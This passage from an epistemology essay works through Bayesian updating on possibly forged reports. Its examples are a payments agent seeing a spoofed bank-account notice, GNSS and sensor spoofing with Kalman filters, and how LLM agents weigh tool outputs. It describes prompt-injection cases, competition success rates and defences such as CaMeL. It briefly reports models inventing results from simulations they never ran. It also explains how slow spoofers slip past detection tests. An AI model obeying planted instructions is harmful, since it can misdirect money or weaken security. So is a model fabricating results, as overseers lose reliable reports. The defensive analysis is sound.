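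He also discusses Stephan Krämer's example of a doctor who says that your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken. The doctor's words seem to be evidence of a break. But they are logically equivalent to "your ankle is sprained", so if sprains and breaks are independent, conditioning on their content cannot make you more confident of a break. On Yablo's rule, your credence in a break rises from .5 to .75 if the doctor is equally likely to have found signs of a sprain alone or of both injuries.

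Conditioning on the fact that the doctor said those words can give the same result. If she would be three times as likely to say them about a broken ankle as about an unbroken one, your credence also rises to .75. Yablo considers it a step backwards to use appearances as inputs instead of how things appear to be. But his rule requires you to judge what the doctor probably found, which takes much the same knowledge of when doctors talk like this.

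## Calculating an update on a message or sensor reading that may be spoofed

An agent that conditions on having received a report has to allow for the chance that somebody forged it. A forger sends the same report whatever the facts are. Even a small chance of forgery can greatly reduce how much the agent should believe the report.

### A change of bank account

Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's invoices finds a notice on a supplier's web page that the supplier's bank account has changed. Suppliers rarely change accounts, so the agent's prior credence in h, the proposition that the account has changed, is .02. A genuine page shows the notice with probability .95 if h is true and .001 if h is false, since somebody might post it by mistake. A spoofed page always shows it.

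Let s be the probability that the page is spoofed, and suppose that it does not depend on whether the account has changed. Then

P(notice | h) = .95 × (1 − s) + s

P(notice | not-h) = .001 × (1 − s) + s.

The agent divides the upper figure by the lower one to get the likelihood ratio, then multiplies this by its prior odds of 1 to 49.

| Spoofing rate s | P(notice given h) | P(notice given not-h) | Likelihood ratio | New credence in h |
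| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | .950 | .001 | 950 | .95 |
| 0.1% | .950 | .002 | 475 | .91 |
| 1% | .951 | .011 | 86 | .64 |
| 10% | .955 | .101 | 9.5 | .16 |

A 1% risk of forgery makes the notice much less likely to be true, because changes of account are also rare. Out of 10,000 pages like this one, 200 belong to suppliers whose account has changed, and about 190 of those show the notice. Of the other 9,800 pages, forgers have spoofed 98, all of which show the notice, and about 10 genuine pages show it by mistake. So about 298 pages show the notice, and it is true on about 190 of them.

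The spoofing rate s also limits the likelihood ratio. P(notice | h) is at most 1 and P(notice | not-h) is at least s, so the ratio is at most 1/s, or 100 at a 1% spoofing rate. Even if genuine pages were never wrong, the agent's credence would reach only .67, so a more careful supplier would hardly help. The agent can become more confident only by lowering the chance of forgery or by finding evidence elsewhere.

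An agent that conditioned on "the account has changed" would ignore all this and become certain. At a 1% spoofing rate, its expected inaccuracy about h after seeing the notice would be .36, compared with .23 for a credence of .64. The practical difference is larger. About 100 of the 298 notices are on spoofed pages, so an agent that pays a $50,000 invoice into the new account has about a one in three chance of sending the money to a forger. Phoning the supplier on a number the agent already has would be well worth the trouble, but an agent that is certain of the change has no reason to do so.

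The agent also has to distinguish whether the supplier has changed its account from whether the number on the page is the supplier's. In two of the 190 cases where the supplier has changed its account, a forger has put his own account number on the page. The agent's credence that the number is the supplier's should therefore be 188/298, or about .63. This is only slightly below the 190/298 for the supplier having changed its account, but the gap would be larger if forgers tended to strike just after a supplier had announced a change.

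### Estimating the spoofing rate

The agent will rarely know the rate s. To judge a single message, it can use its average estimate of the rate, but it should not average the credences that the different rates would give. Suppose the agent thinks rates of 0.1% and 10% equally likely. The average rate is 5.05%, and the formula then gives a credence of .27. Averaging the credences for the two rates, .91 and .16, would give about .53. That is too high because the notice is itself evidence about the rate. It is far more likely to appear if spoofing is common, so seeing it raises the agent's credence in the 10% rate from .5 to about .85.

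A good record is weaker evidence than it may seem. If forgers spoofed 1% of an agent's messages at random, 300 messages would still have about a 5% chance of containing no forgery. Past messages may also be a poor guide to future ones. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2016 survey of attacks on satellite navigation described smartphones as an unlikely target because of assumed practical limitations. Researchers later showed that such attacks were feasible, and in one experiment a driver followed false directions to a place up to a kilometre from his intended destination.

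Some false signals are accidents. At a 2017 conference in Portland, someone did not properly terminate a satellite signal simulator, and many phones within about 10 metres locked on to its signals and reported the wrong date or time. An agent deciding whether to believe its clock should include such accidents in s, since they have the same effect as an attack.

Attackers also choose their targets, so the amount of money at stake is evidence about whether a notice is forged. Suppose that forgers spoof 0.1% of the pages on which a $500 payment depends, 1% of those on which $50,000 depends and 10% of those on which $5 million depends. The same notice should then leave the agent .91, .64 or .16 confident, respectively, that the account has changed. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes can by themselves affect what it is rational to believe, but these differences in confidence don't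 depend on the answer.

The rate also depends on the agent's own habits. If the agent phones every supplier before using a new account, forgers gain nothing from forging a page and may give up. The agent cannot then treat the low rate as a reason to stop phoning, because the rate stays low only while the agent keeps phoning.

The attacker may even be the person who holds the device. In *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, Psiaki and Humphreys describe a fishing boat captain who wants his own receiver to show that he stayed out of restricted waters. Argo and colleagues mention ride-share drivers who could inflate fares by making their phones record a longer trip.

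### Corroboration from sources with a common attacker

Suppose the payments agent finds the same notice on a second page, which also has a 1% chance of being spoofed. If the two pages go wrong independently, the agent multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio of 86 again, and its credence rises from .64 to .99.

Now suppose that anyone able to spoof one page would spoof both. The chance of two notices is

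.99 × .95² + .01 = .903 if the account has changed

.99 × .001² + .01 = .010 if it has not.

The likelihood ratio is about 90 instead of 86, and the agent's credence rises only from .64 to .65. The second page makes an honest mistake much less likely, but the attacker was already the main danger. Even a hundred more pages under the same attacker could not raise the ratio above 100.

Most cases fall in between. If a fifth of each page's 1% risk comes from an attacker who would spoof both, the second notice raises the agent's credence to about .90. So even a small shared risk can account for most of the remaining doubt once the agent has several sources.

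Satellite navigation has the same problem. A receiver uses the travel times of radio signals to estimate its distance from several satellites. With five or more of these estimates, called pseudoranges, it can check whether they are consistent. Psiaki and Humphreys explain that this check catches an unsophisticated spoofer, but not one who calculates every false signal from a single false position, because those signals agree with one another. To take over without causing a jump, such a spoofer lines up each false signal with the real one, raises its power until the receiver follows it, and then moves all the false signals together.

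Better checks use something that the spoofer would find hard to fake at the same time. Real signals arrive from all over the sky, so a receiver with several antennas can detect possible spoofing when they all seem to come from one direction. A ship's compass can show that the reported heading is wrong. In one test on a yacht, the false signals put its speed above 900 knots, its altitude 23 kilometres below sea level and its course underneath Italy and Sicily. The crew easily detected the attack, since the yacht could not exceed 16 knots. They might not have noticed an attack that changed the readings more gradually.

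### A sensor reading and a Kalman filter

A position sensor gives a number that is usually slightly wrong. Engineers often process such readings with a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts a quantity and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. The variance of a prediction is its expected squared error. Suppose a filter predicts a vehicle's position along a road with a variance of 4, and the sensor's noise has a variance of 1.

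1. The filter calculates how far to trust the reading. This figure is called the gain, and here it is 4/(4 + 1) = .8.
2. It moves its estimate .8 of the way from the prediction to the reading.
3. It reduces the variance to (1 − .8) × 4 = .8.
4. Before the next reading it predicts the vehicle's new position and increases the variance to allow for movements it cannot foresee. If it adds 3.2, the variance returns to 4 and the gain stays at .8.

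If the errors are normally distributed, this is conditionalisation. The filter conditions on the fact that the sensor gave a certain reading, not on the vehicle being where the reading places it. But it assumes that only ordinary noise can make the reading differ from the vehicle's true position. As *Secure Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles against Adversarial Cyber Attacks* (2016) explains, an engineer can treat an attack as extra noise, but a Kalman filter is likely to fail if the attack does not behave like normally distributed noise. GPS spoofers often make their signals resemble normal ones, or replay genuine signals captured elsewhere.

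A common precaution is a gate, which rejects any reading too far from the prediction. The difference between a genuine reading and the prediction has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.24. A gate that lets through 95% of genuine readings therefore accepts differences of up to 1.96 × 2.24, or about 4.4 units. A reading 4 units off passes the gate and moves the estimate by 3.2 units, while the gate rejects a reading 8 units off.

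An agent could instead calculate the probability that each reading is spoofed. Suppose it gives this a prior of .05 and thinks that a spoofed reading is equally likely to fall anywhere within 50 units of the prediction, which is a probability density of .01 per unit. Let d be the difference between the reading and the prediction, and f(d) the density of honest readings at that difference. Then

P(spoofed | d) = (.05 × .01) / (.05 × .01 + .95 × f(d)).

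For a normal distribution with variance 5, f(4) is about .036 and f(8) about .0003. A reading 4 units from the prediction is almost certainly honest, while one 8 units away is spoofed with probability .0005/.00078, or about .64. The agent should keep its prediction if the reading is spoofed and move it .8 of the way to the reading if the reading is honest, so its best average estimate moves by .8 × d × P(honest | d).

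| Distance from prediction | Shift with no gate | Shift with 95% gate | Probability spoofed | Shift allowing for spoofing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | .01 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0 | .10 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 0 | .64 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0 | .98 | .1 |

The gate discards a good deal of information. It ignores a reading 6 units off, which is probably honest, and on these assumptions about half the readings it rejects are honest. It also makes the estimate jump, because a reading just inside the limit moves the estimate by 3.5 and one just outside doesn't move it at all.

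The probabilistic model also has a fault if the agent keeps only the average. After a reading 8 units from the predicted position, the vehicle is probably either near that position or about 6.4 units from it. The average, 2.3 units, falls between the two, where the vehicle is less likely to be. The reading raises the agent's overall variance from 4 to about 12, so the agent is less certain where the vehicle is. A plain filter would have reported a variance of .8.

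### Spoofers who stay inside the limits

The density of .01 for a spoofed reading 4 units off depends on spoofers choosing their errors at random. A spoofer who knew about the gate would not do that. If the agent thinks such a spoofer would aim between 3 and 5 units beyond the prediction, with every error in that range equally likely, the density is .5 instead. The probability that the reading is spoofed is then .42, and the estimate should move by about 1.8 instead of 3.2. The agent therefore needs some idea of what a spoofer would try to do, as well as how common spoofers are.

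A spoofer can also do more damage with many small errors than with one large one. Suppose the vehicle is standing still and he places every reading 4 units beyond the filter's latest prediction. Each reading passes the gate, and after ten of them the estimate is 32 units off. The agent can catch him by adding up the differences between the readings and the predictions, since these tend to cancel out when the readings are genuine. After two spoofed readings the total is 8, whereas the total for two genuine readings would be within about 6.2 of zero 95% of the time.

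The spoofer can respond by slowing down. If he places each reading only 1 unit beyond the prediction, the total does not leave the 95% range until the twentieth reading, when the estimate is already 16 units off. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) describes a similar case involving a receiver's clock. The receiver tests whether a spoofer has captured it by combining changes in its measured clock drift over several moments, so the spoofer must optimise his attack against that test.

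Waiting for more readings makes such a test more reliable but gives the spoofer more time. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) try to shorten this delay by monitoring a drone's learned controller instead of the satellite signal. Part of the controller continually estimates how well the flight is likely to go, and their method checks for a change in the pattern of these estimates. They report that it detected slow spoofing more accurately than conventional detectors, with fewer false alarms. Since the method infers an attack from its effects on the controller, it is more useful for noticing a problem than for finding the drone's true position.

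### Finding sensors that can be trusted

The calculations so far need a prior for spoofing and a model of the spoofer. Work on secure state estimation replaces both with a limit on how many sensors an attacker can control. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) begins with three sensors that measure the same quantity, one of which an attacker may control. Without noise, the problem is trivial because the two intact sensors agree. With noise, all three normally differ slightly, so disagreement does not prove an attack.

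Their method runs a Kalman filter on each pair of sensors and looks for a pair whose readings stay consistent with that pair's own estimate over a long enough period. Every pair includes at least one intact sensor, so if the chosen pair includes the attacked sensor, that sensor must have stayed close to an intact one and can have done little harm. The method therefore doesn't need to identify the attacked sensor, only to detect attacks that make the estimate worse than normal.

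Suppose an attacker controls k sensors and there is no noise. Mishra and colleagues cite the result that an agent can work out the exact state if and only if it could still do so after losing any 2k of its sensors. This condition can be stricter than requiring a majority of good sensors. Three sensors of the same kind satisfy it for k = 1, because any one of them would be enough to work out the state. Two sensors do not, because if one shows 0 and the other 8, either could be the one under attack.

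*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) requires only that the agent could still work out the state after losing as many sensors as the attacker controls. The method goes through every combination of sensors that might be intact and lists the states that fit their readings, of which there may be several but only finitely many. With the readings 0 and 8, a controller could then look for a manoeuvre that is safe in either position, without deciding which sensor to believe.

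These guarantees hold only if the attacker stays within the assumed limit. One radio transmitter could deceive three receivers at once, which makes k equal to 3. *Secure Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles against Adversarial Cyber Attacks* finds that its method, which makes no assumption about the form of the attack, occasionally fails as the attacker controls more of the sensors. The paper recommends combining the method with a Kalman filter.

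### What each position tells the agent

For a classical internalist, the payments agent's evidence is the text in its input, and the vehicle's evidence is that a certain number has arrived. The calculations above treat the evidence this way, so at a 1% spoofing rate the agent's credence that the account has changed is .64.

A worldly internalist could take the agent's evidence to be "the account has changed", and conditioning on that would make the agent certain of the change. On Comesaña's definition, this is probably not the agent's evidence, since the agent infers the change from the notice, and knowing about forgers might defeat the appearance anyway. A better candidate is "the supplier's page shows the notice", which is still about the world and can be false. For example, agents usually reach web pages through a tool wrapper, a program that fetches the page and passes on its text, and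 an attacker might alter the wrapper so that it inserts the notice.

Suppose the wrapper has a .5% chance of doing this, in addition to the page's 1% chance of being spoofed. If the agent conditions on "the page shows the notice", it has no doubts about the wrapper, and its credence is .64. If it conditions on having received that evidence, it must allow for both risks, and its credence is .55. The difference illustrates Littlejohn and Dutant's general objection that an agent with fallible evidence should update on the fact that it has that evidence.

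The 95% gate treats readings much as the reply from defeat treats appearances. It accepts a reading in full unless something counts against it, in which case it discards the reading. The gate's losses suggest that a worldly internalist should treat defeat as a matter of degree. But if she weights each appearance by the probability that it is false, she is doing the calculation the classical internalist recommended.

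An externalist can say that the payments agent learns of the change if the page is genuine and the notice is true, and otherwise learns only that the notice appeared. If the agent responds in the same way to both, Gallow's rule tells it to average over what it might have learned. Its credence is 1 in the one case and .018 in the other, and the case where it learns of the change has probability .632 given the notice. So its credence in the change should be

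1 × .632 + .018 × .368 = .64.

As in the red wall case, the classical internalist recommends this credence, because the agent cannot respond differently to genuine and spoofed inputs.

Extra sensors can remove that limitation. Mishra and colleagues compare their method with an "oracle", an imaginary estimator that is told which sensors the attacker controls. The oracle resembles an externalist's agent that always responds correctly to its evidence. Even the oracle can guarantee no more accuracy than the least informative set of intact sensors allows, because an attacker can make the sensors he controls report only zeros. Their method achieves the same guarantee without that information, provided that the agent has enough sensors and observes them for long enough. In that setting, the agent can act on the externalist's distinction between good and bad cases.

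### Whether an input log is secure

In each of these calculations, the agent is certain that some text or number has arrived. Schoenfield concludes that much of the programme of justifying rational belief by accuracy is committed to there being a class of propositions that rational agents are certain of if and only if they are true. For a software agent, "my input log contains this message" seems a good candidate, because the log is a stored record that the agent can read again.

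An altered wrapper can put a notice in the log that was never on any page. The agent would then be right that the log contains the notice but wrong to conclude that the page showed it. The wrapper is also a shared source of error when the agent uses it to read several pages. If the agent reads two pages with independent 1% risks through the same wrapper, its credence in the change of account should be about .78 rather than .99, and reading more pages through that wrapper could never raise it past .80.

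Someone might also change the log after the message arrives. "My log now contains the notice" would still be true, but "I received the notice on Monday" might not be. An agent that relies on an editable record of Monday's messages has good reason to be uncertain what its evidence was that day. It can avoid a mistake by conditioning only on what the log contains now, but it then needs a probability that someone has edited the log.

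Deletions are harder to allow for than insertions. At a 1% spoofing rate, the agent's credence that the page is spoofed is .34 after it reads the notice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a supplier whose page has been spoofed would have sent a warning by now. If the agent's log contains no warning, its credence should fall to about .20. But if anyone who spoofed the page would also delete warnings from the log, the absence of a warning is not evidence either way, and the agent's credence should stay at .34. To update on its total evidence, an agent has to know that nothing is missing from the log, and it cannot learn that by reading the log.

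Cryptography can close some of these gaps. Wesson, Evans and Humphreys (2013) describe digital signatures, which a sender creates with a secret key and a recipient checks with a matching public one. A valid signature confirms that the key's owner generated the message and that nobody modified it in transit. It does not confirm that the message is true, and a forger who steals the supplier's key can sign any message. A signature alone also does not prove that a message is new. Psiaki and Humphreys describe attackers who record genuine satellite signals and rebroadcast them, which can work even against encrypted military signals. Checking a signature on a navigation message may also take seconds or minutes, which may be too long for a drone, though not for a payments agent.

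The agent also has to learn the result of the check. If the program that reports "signature valid" runs inside a wrapper that an attacker has altered, the report is one more message from the same source. It is better to run the check on a separate machine that the agent and its tools cannot write to, because an attacker would then have to break into both the wrapper and that machine.

The log might then contain the notice while a separate audit record shows that no such message arrived. Littlejohn and Dutant consider a similar conflict for classical internalists, in which a person has one experience and a second that seems to show she does not have the first. They suggest that some internalists would deny that this can happen, while others would keep both experiences as evidence or let one defeat the other. For the software agent, conditioning on both records seems best. It then only needs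 to estimate how probable this combination would be if someone had altered the log, if someone had altered the audit record, and if the audit program had missed a message, without deciding which record counts as its evidence.

"This text is in my input now" is more secure than any claim about what a page showed or what arrived on Monday, because it is true even if a forger inserted the text. The agent could still misread a long input or work from an inaccurate summary of it, and how often language-model agents do so is an empirical question. If it reads the input correctly, it has a proposition much like the ones classical internalists want. But that proposition supports conclusions about the bank account only when combined with the agent's credences about how such text gets into its input. If the agent stores those credences in the same memory, it has to protect them too. An attacker who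 changed its estimate of the spoofing rate from 10% to 0.1% would raise its credence in the notice from .16 to .91 without altering the log. An attacker who staged everything the agent could observe could do this without access to its memory.

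## How far language-model agents separate a claim from the report of it

The payments agent should reason from the fact that a notice is in its input and from how such notices get there. If the agent runs on a large language model, it has no separate place to keep that fact, because the notice arrives as text in the same sequence as the company's instructions and the agent's own earlier reasoning. Whether the agent treats the notice as true or as something a page showed depends mostly on what the model learned in training.

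### One sequence of text

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a model's input as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from a program such as a web browser. When the agent calls a tool, the application adds the result to the list and runs the model again. Before the model runs, software converts the messages into tokens, which are units of text such as a word or part of a word.

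A tool message therefore indicates that a program returned the text, but not whether the text is true or even who wrote it, since a browser returns a bank's page and a forger's page in the same kind of message. The model then predicts the next token from the whole sequence. A Kalman filter, by contrast, keeps its readings separate from its estimate, and a stated noise variance limits how far one reading can move that estimate. A standard language model has no such variable, and labels on the text affect its output only because it was trained to respond to them.

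The labels can also be wrong. The application sets each role, and OpenAI notes that developers can send assistant messages that the model never generated. The role alone does not distinguish these messages from real ones. ChatGPT's software also cuts material from conversations that grow too long. A model's input can therefore contain the same kinds of insertions and deletions that made the payments agent's log unreliable.

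### Believing a claim and obeying an instruction

Suppose a forged page states that a supplier's account has changed. An agent that believes this may send money to the forger, although the page contains no instructions. If the page instead contains an instruction for any AI agent reading it to pay a certain account at once, an agent may obey without forming any view about the supplier. The second attack is a prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction.

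The two failures need different remedies. Whether an agent should obey a source depends on the source's authority, and the agent can deny all web pages authority without estimating how often forgers attack them. But an agent that gave no weight to claims on web pages would learn nothing from the web. To weigh those claims, it needs something like the likelihood ratios in the spoofing calculation.

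An attacker can also make an agent obey by giving it a false belief. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the agent to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, where an intruder has added directives that would weaken the protection of staff accounts. Because the user did tell it to follow the wiki, an agent that believes the IT department wrote the directives will carry them out. OpenAI wants the model to notice that an IT department would be unlikely to write them, and to ask the user before acting.

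In another example, the two updates point in opposite directions. A developer asks the model whether a blog comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and contains an assurance, addressed to language models, that it is definitely not spam. Conditioning on the content of that assurance would make the model certain that the comment is not spam. But honest commenters rarely write such things, so conditioning on the fact that the comment contains the assurance should make the model more confident that it is spam, which is the answer OpenAI wants.

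### Retrieved text and prior knowledge

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a model's input contradicts what it learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads "The capital of France is London" before a factual question. The paper cites work from 2021 in which models often kept to memorised facts.

Many systems now try to make models do the opposite. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, on the assumption that they are more reliable than the model's memory. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tests this assumption by keeping a question fixed and changing only the information supplied with it. One method it tests, AdaCAD, makes the supplied text influence the model's answer more strongly. On questions the model could answer correctly without help, AdaCAD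 gave a wrong answer 70% of the time when the supplied text was wrong, compared with 20% for a model that simply read the same text.

AdaCAD shifts the output furthest towards the context when the context and the model conflict. But a conflict shows only that at least one of them is wrong, not which one. The paper's remedy is to give the system a prior probability that the context is reliable. The payments agent needed such a prior too.

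A model that trusts its sources too much can make the same mistakes as one that takes every sentence to be true, so the figure of 20% does not show that the model conditioned on the claim in the context. Suppose a model has credence .9 in its own answer and .1 in a rival answer, and then reads a page that gives the rival. If it thinks the page is 19 times as likely to give the rival answer when that answer is correct as when it is wrong, its credence in the rival should rise to .68. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of model by varying the source while keeping the claim the same.

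### Unreliable and repeated sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this with 13 open-weight models. They used fictional people, buildings and organisations, so the models could have no prior knowledge of them. Each test contained two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a date of birth. The researchers first measured the probability the model gave each answer when neither table had a source. They then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users or private individuals, and measured how much the probabilities changed. They presented each of the 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders, because models can favour an answer for its position.

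All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and in the overall ranking government agencies came first and newspapers second. The tables contradict each other, so a model could not condition on both. Conditioning only on their content could not produce these preferences either, because the content stayed the same. The models must therefore be responding to who made the claim.

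They respond badly, however, when a claim appears twice. The researchers set a table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media claim appears | Number of users | Number of copies | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two tables from different users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
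| One table naming both users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Two tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

The change is measured relative to a single table from one user. Suppose the agency's table has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the agency's answer, and a user's table has a ratio of 2 in favour of the other answer. With one user, the odds are 3 to 2 for the agency's answer, or a credence of .6. A second, independent user changes the odds to 3 to 4, or a credence of about .43. A second copy of the table from the same user should leave the credence at .6, because a copy repeats the claim whether or not it is true.

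A second copy of a claim moved the models almost as much when it came from the same user as when it came from a new one, and all of them then preferred the repeated claim. Naming a second user above a single table had little effect. Conditioning on content would not explain this, since an agent that is already certain of a claim learns nothing by reading it again. The models behave more as if each copy came from a new witness. An attacker with a single unreliable account may therefore be able to outweigh a better source by getting the same text into the input twice.

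Schuster and colleagues also instructed the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They had more success when they trained one of the smallest models to answer the same way with and without a repeated table, and also instructed it to consider credibility. When a government source faced an unattributed claim, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

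These models had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, and a model that reasoned first might notice that two tables were identical. But most of the models remained reluctant to suspend judgement even when the researchers let them say that the question could not be answered. That would have been the sensible reply when two tables were equally plausible and neither had a source.

Asking a model which of two sources is more credible doesn't reliably reveal which it will favour when they conflict. In the researchers' tests, the models' answers mostly matched their behaviour, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they significantly favoured one source when asked and the other when they had to resolve a conflict.

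Asking a model to judge its sources does not always improve its answers much. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), the model gpt-oss-20b rated the trustworthiness of the retrieved documents before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. But the score was already high, so there may have been few mistakes that better judgements about sources could correct.

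### How close the updates come to Bayes' rule

To update on a report, an agent has to estimate how probable the report would be under each hypothesis and then combine these estimates with its prior. Language models seem better at combining these probabilities than at estimating them.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of tossing biased coins. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and their errors came mainly from poor priors about the coins. The observed tosses outweighed explicit instructions about a coin's bias. If the models had been certain of the stated bias, the tosses should not have changed their predictions. They may have treated the instruction as a fallible report or failed to use it.

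*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models from five families and finds that larger and more capable ones update more coherently. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) finds that models respond inconsistently to conflicting evidence and become less confident when they receive irrelevant evidence. This loss of confidence could be a mistake about e, since irrelevant evidence should not change a credence. It could also be a reasonable response to Ee, since a person's offering irrelevant evidence can be a sign that they may have had nothing better.

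*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes a more demanding test, set in invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model receives a prior over the classes and the exact probability of each experimental result given each class. It then chooses experiments and works out how probable each class is. The researchers compare its answers with those of a program that applies Bayes' rule.

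When five open-weight models had to answer without reasoning first, they ended up giving the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent running its own experiments. Three of the models could also reason before answering, and when they did, they came close to the exact answers.

A harder version had no exact formula available, so solving it required a simulation. Models identified the need for one, but when they could not run code, they sometimes reported results from simulations they had not run. A later reasoning step could then treat those invented results as evidence. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote and ran a real simulation, and its results closely matched the correct probabilities.

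In these tests, the prompt specifies how results are produced, and nobody forges any. Conditioning on a result therefore leads to the same credences about the proteins as conditioning on having received it. A model can get a perfect score even if it cannot account for unreliable sources.

Without such a specification, the model has to supply the likelihoods itself. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) covers this harder task, in which an agent updates its forecast of an event as it reads new information. It reports that a model asked directly for the logarithm of a likelihood ratio gave inflated figures, often with the wrong sign, which means that the agent counts evidence for an event as evidence against it. Having the model score the evidence separately under each hypothesis worked better. For the payments agent, this would mean asking how likely the notice is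 if the account has changed and how likely it is if the account has not.

### How often prompt injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to make agents take harmful actions by planting text in material the agents would read. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the action and the attack passed a test of concealment. Of more than 271,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the 13 models. Robustness depended more on the model's family and training than on its general capability.

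The participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which many real attackers cannot. But a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and at 8.5% per attempt they would be almost certain to.

How often attacks succeed also depends on where the planted text appears. In *LivePI* (2026), email attacks succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks through Gist, a service for sharing snippets of text and code, never succeeded against four of the models but succeeded 20% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. *LivePI* concludes that stronger models alone may not fully solve the problem.

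Attacks can do harm even if the agent does not obey them. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a language-model judge and 15.4% according to automatic checks. By the judge's count, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one. That model is old and small by current standards, so its results may not carry over to newer ones. Differences in attackers, tasks and definitions of success also make the three sets of rates hard to compare.

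### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when several conflict. In the October 2025 version, tool outputs, attachments and quoted text have no authority unless someone with authority grants it in an instruction. The model should treat any instructions they contain as information. OpenAI advises developers to put outside text in specially marked blocks or a structured format such as JSON, because the model may otherwise have extreme difficulty distinguishing it from the developer's instructions.

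The model should also consider where the text came from. An instruction file in the project the agent is working on probably deserves more trust than a stray download. OpenAI says that an arbitrary web page deserves no trust, but it is referring to whether the model should follow the page's instructions. Applied to claims, this rule would give every web page a likelihood ratio of 1. OpenAI also recommends that developers tell the model enough about each tool to judge the tool's trustworthiness, which supplies part of a source model.

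OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an 18 August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The update concerns which claims a model accepts more than whose instructions it follows.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for the company's Claude models, groups tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs". Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should be more sceptical of unreliable websites. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, rather than follow them directly. In the notation used for evidence, this means Claude should respond to Ee and leave e open.

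The same rule covers text from other copies of Claude. An agent that gives part of a task to a subagent should treat the subagent's output as a conversational input, not as an instruction from someone it works for. It should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow these documents. The documents also leave the hardest part of assessing a report, deciding how much to believe it, to the model's judgement. The companies can tell a model to be sceptical of a poor website, but too much scepticism also causes problems, and the right amount depends on facts such as how often forgers attack pages of that kind and how much money is at stake.

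### Defences that track where data came from

A developer can use ordinary software, rather than the model itself, to keep track of which text is untrusted. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes one such system, CaMeL. One language model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot call any tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the data that the program needs. The software records the source of each piece of data and checks that record against a security policy before it lets the program call a tool.

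In the payments example, the program might fetch the supplier's page, extract the account number and pay the invoice. Text on the page cannot add a step to this program, but it can supply a false account number. The number keeps its label when the program passes it to the payment tool, so a policy could require an employee to approve any account number that came from a web page.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email and making payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL has difficulty partly because some tasks depend on instructions in the untrusted text. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the model that plans the work cannot write the full program without knowing what the email says.

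The defence controls what false information can do, but doesn't identify it. If the user only asks whether the supplier has changed its account, the second model might read the forged notice and return "yes". The label would correctly record that this answer came from a web page, but someone would still have to decide how much to believe the page. A policy that always required approval would be safe but slow.

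### What behaviour reveals about evidence

A successful prompt injection shows that an agent gave authority to the wrong text, but not what the agent took to be true. The experiments on sources are more informative, but they mostly reveal poor estimates of the sources' reliability and independence rather than conditioning on content alone. AdaCAD comes closer to conditioning on content alone, although its engineers built the preference for retrieved text into the method.

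A more direct test would be to give a model a report, ask for its credences, and then tell it the source was forged. If the model had conditioned on the report's content, it would be certain of that content, and ordinary conditionalisation would never lower that certainty. If it had instead conditioned on receiving the report, it could return to its earlier credence, as the agent in front of the wall did on learning about the red lamp.

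Even this test would not be conclusive. A language model works from its whole input each time it answers, so it resembles an agent that recalculates from a fixed initial prior. It could treat the claim as evidence in its first answer but not in the next. Its final credence would then be the same as if it had conditioned on the report from the start.

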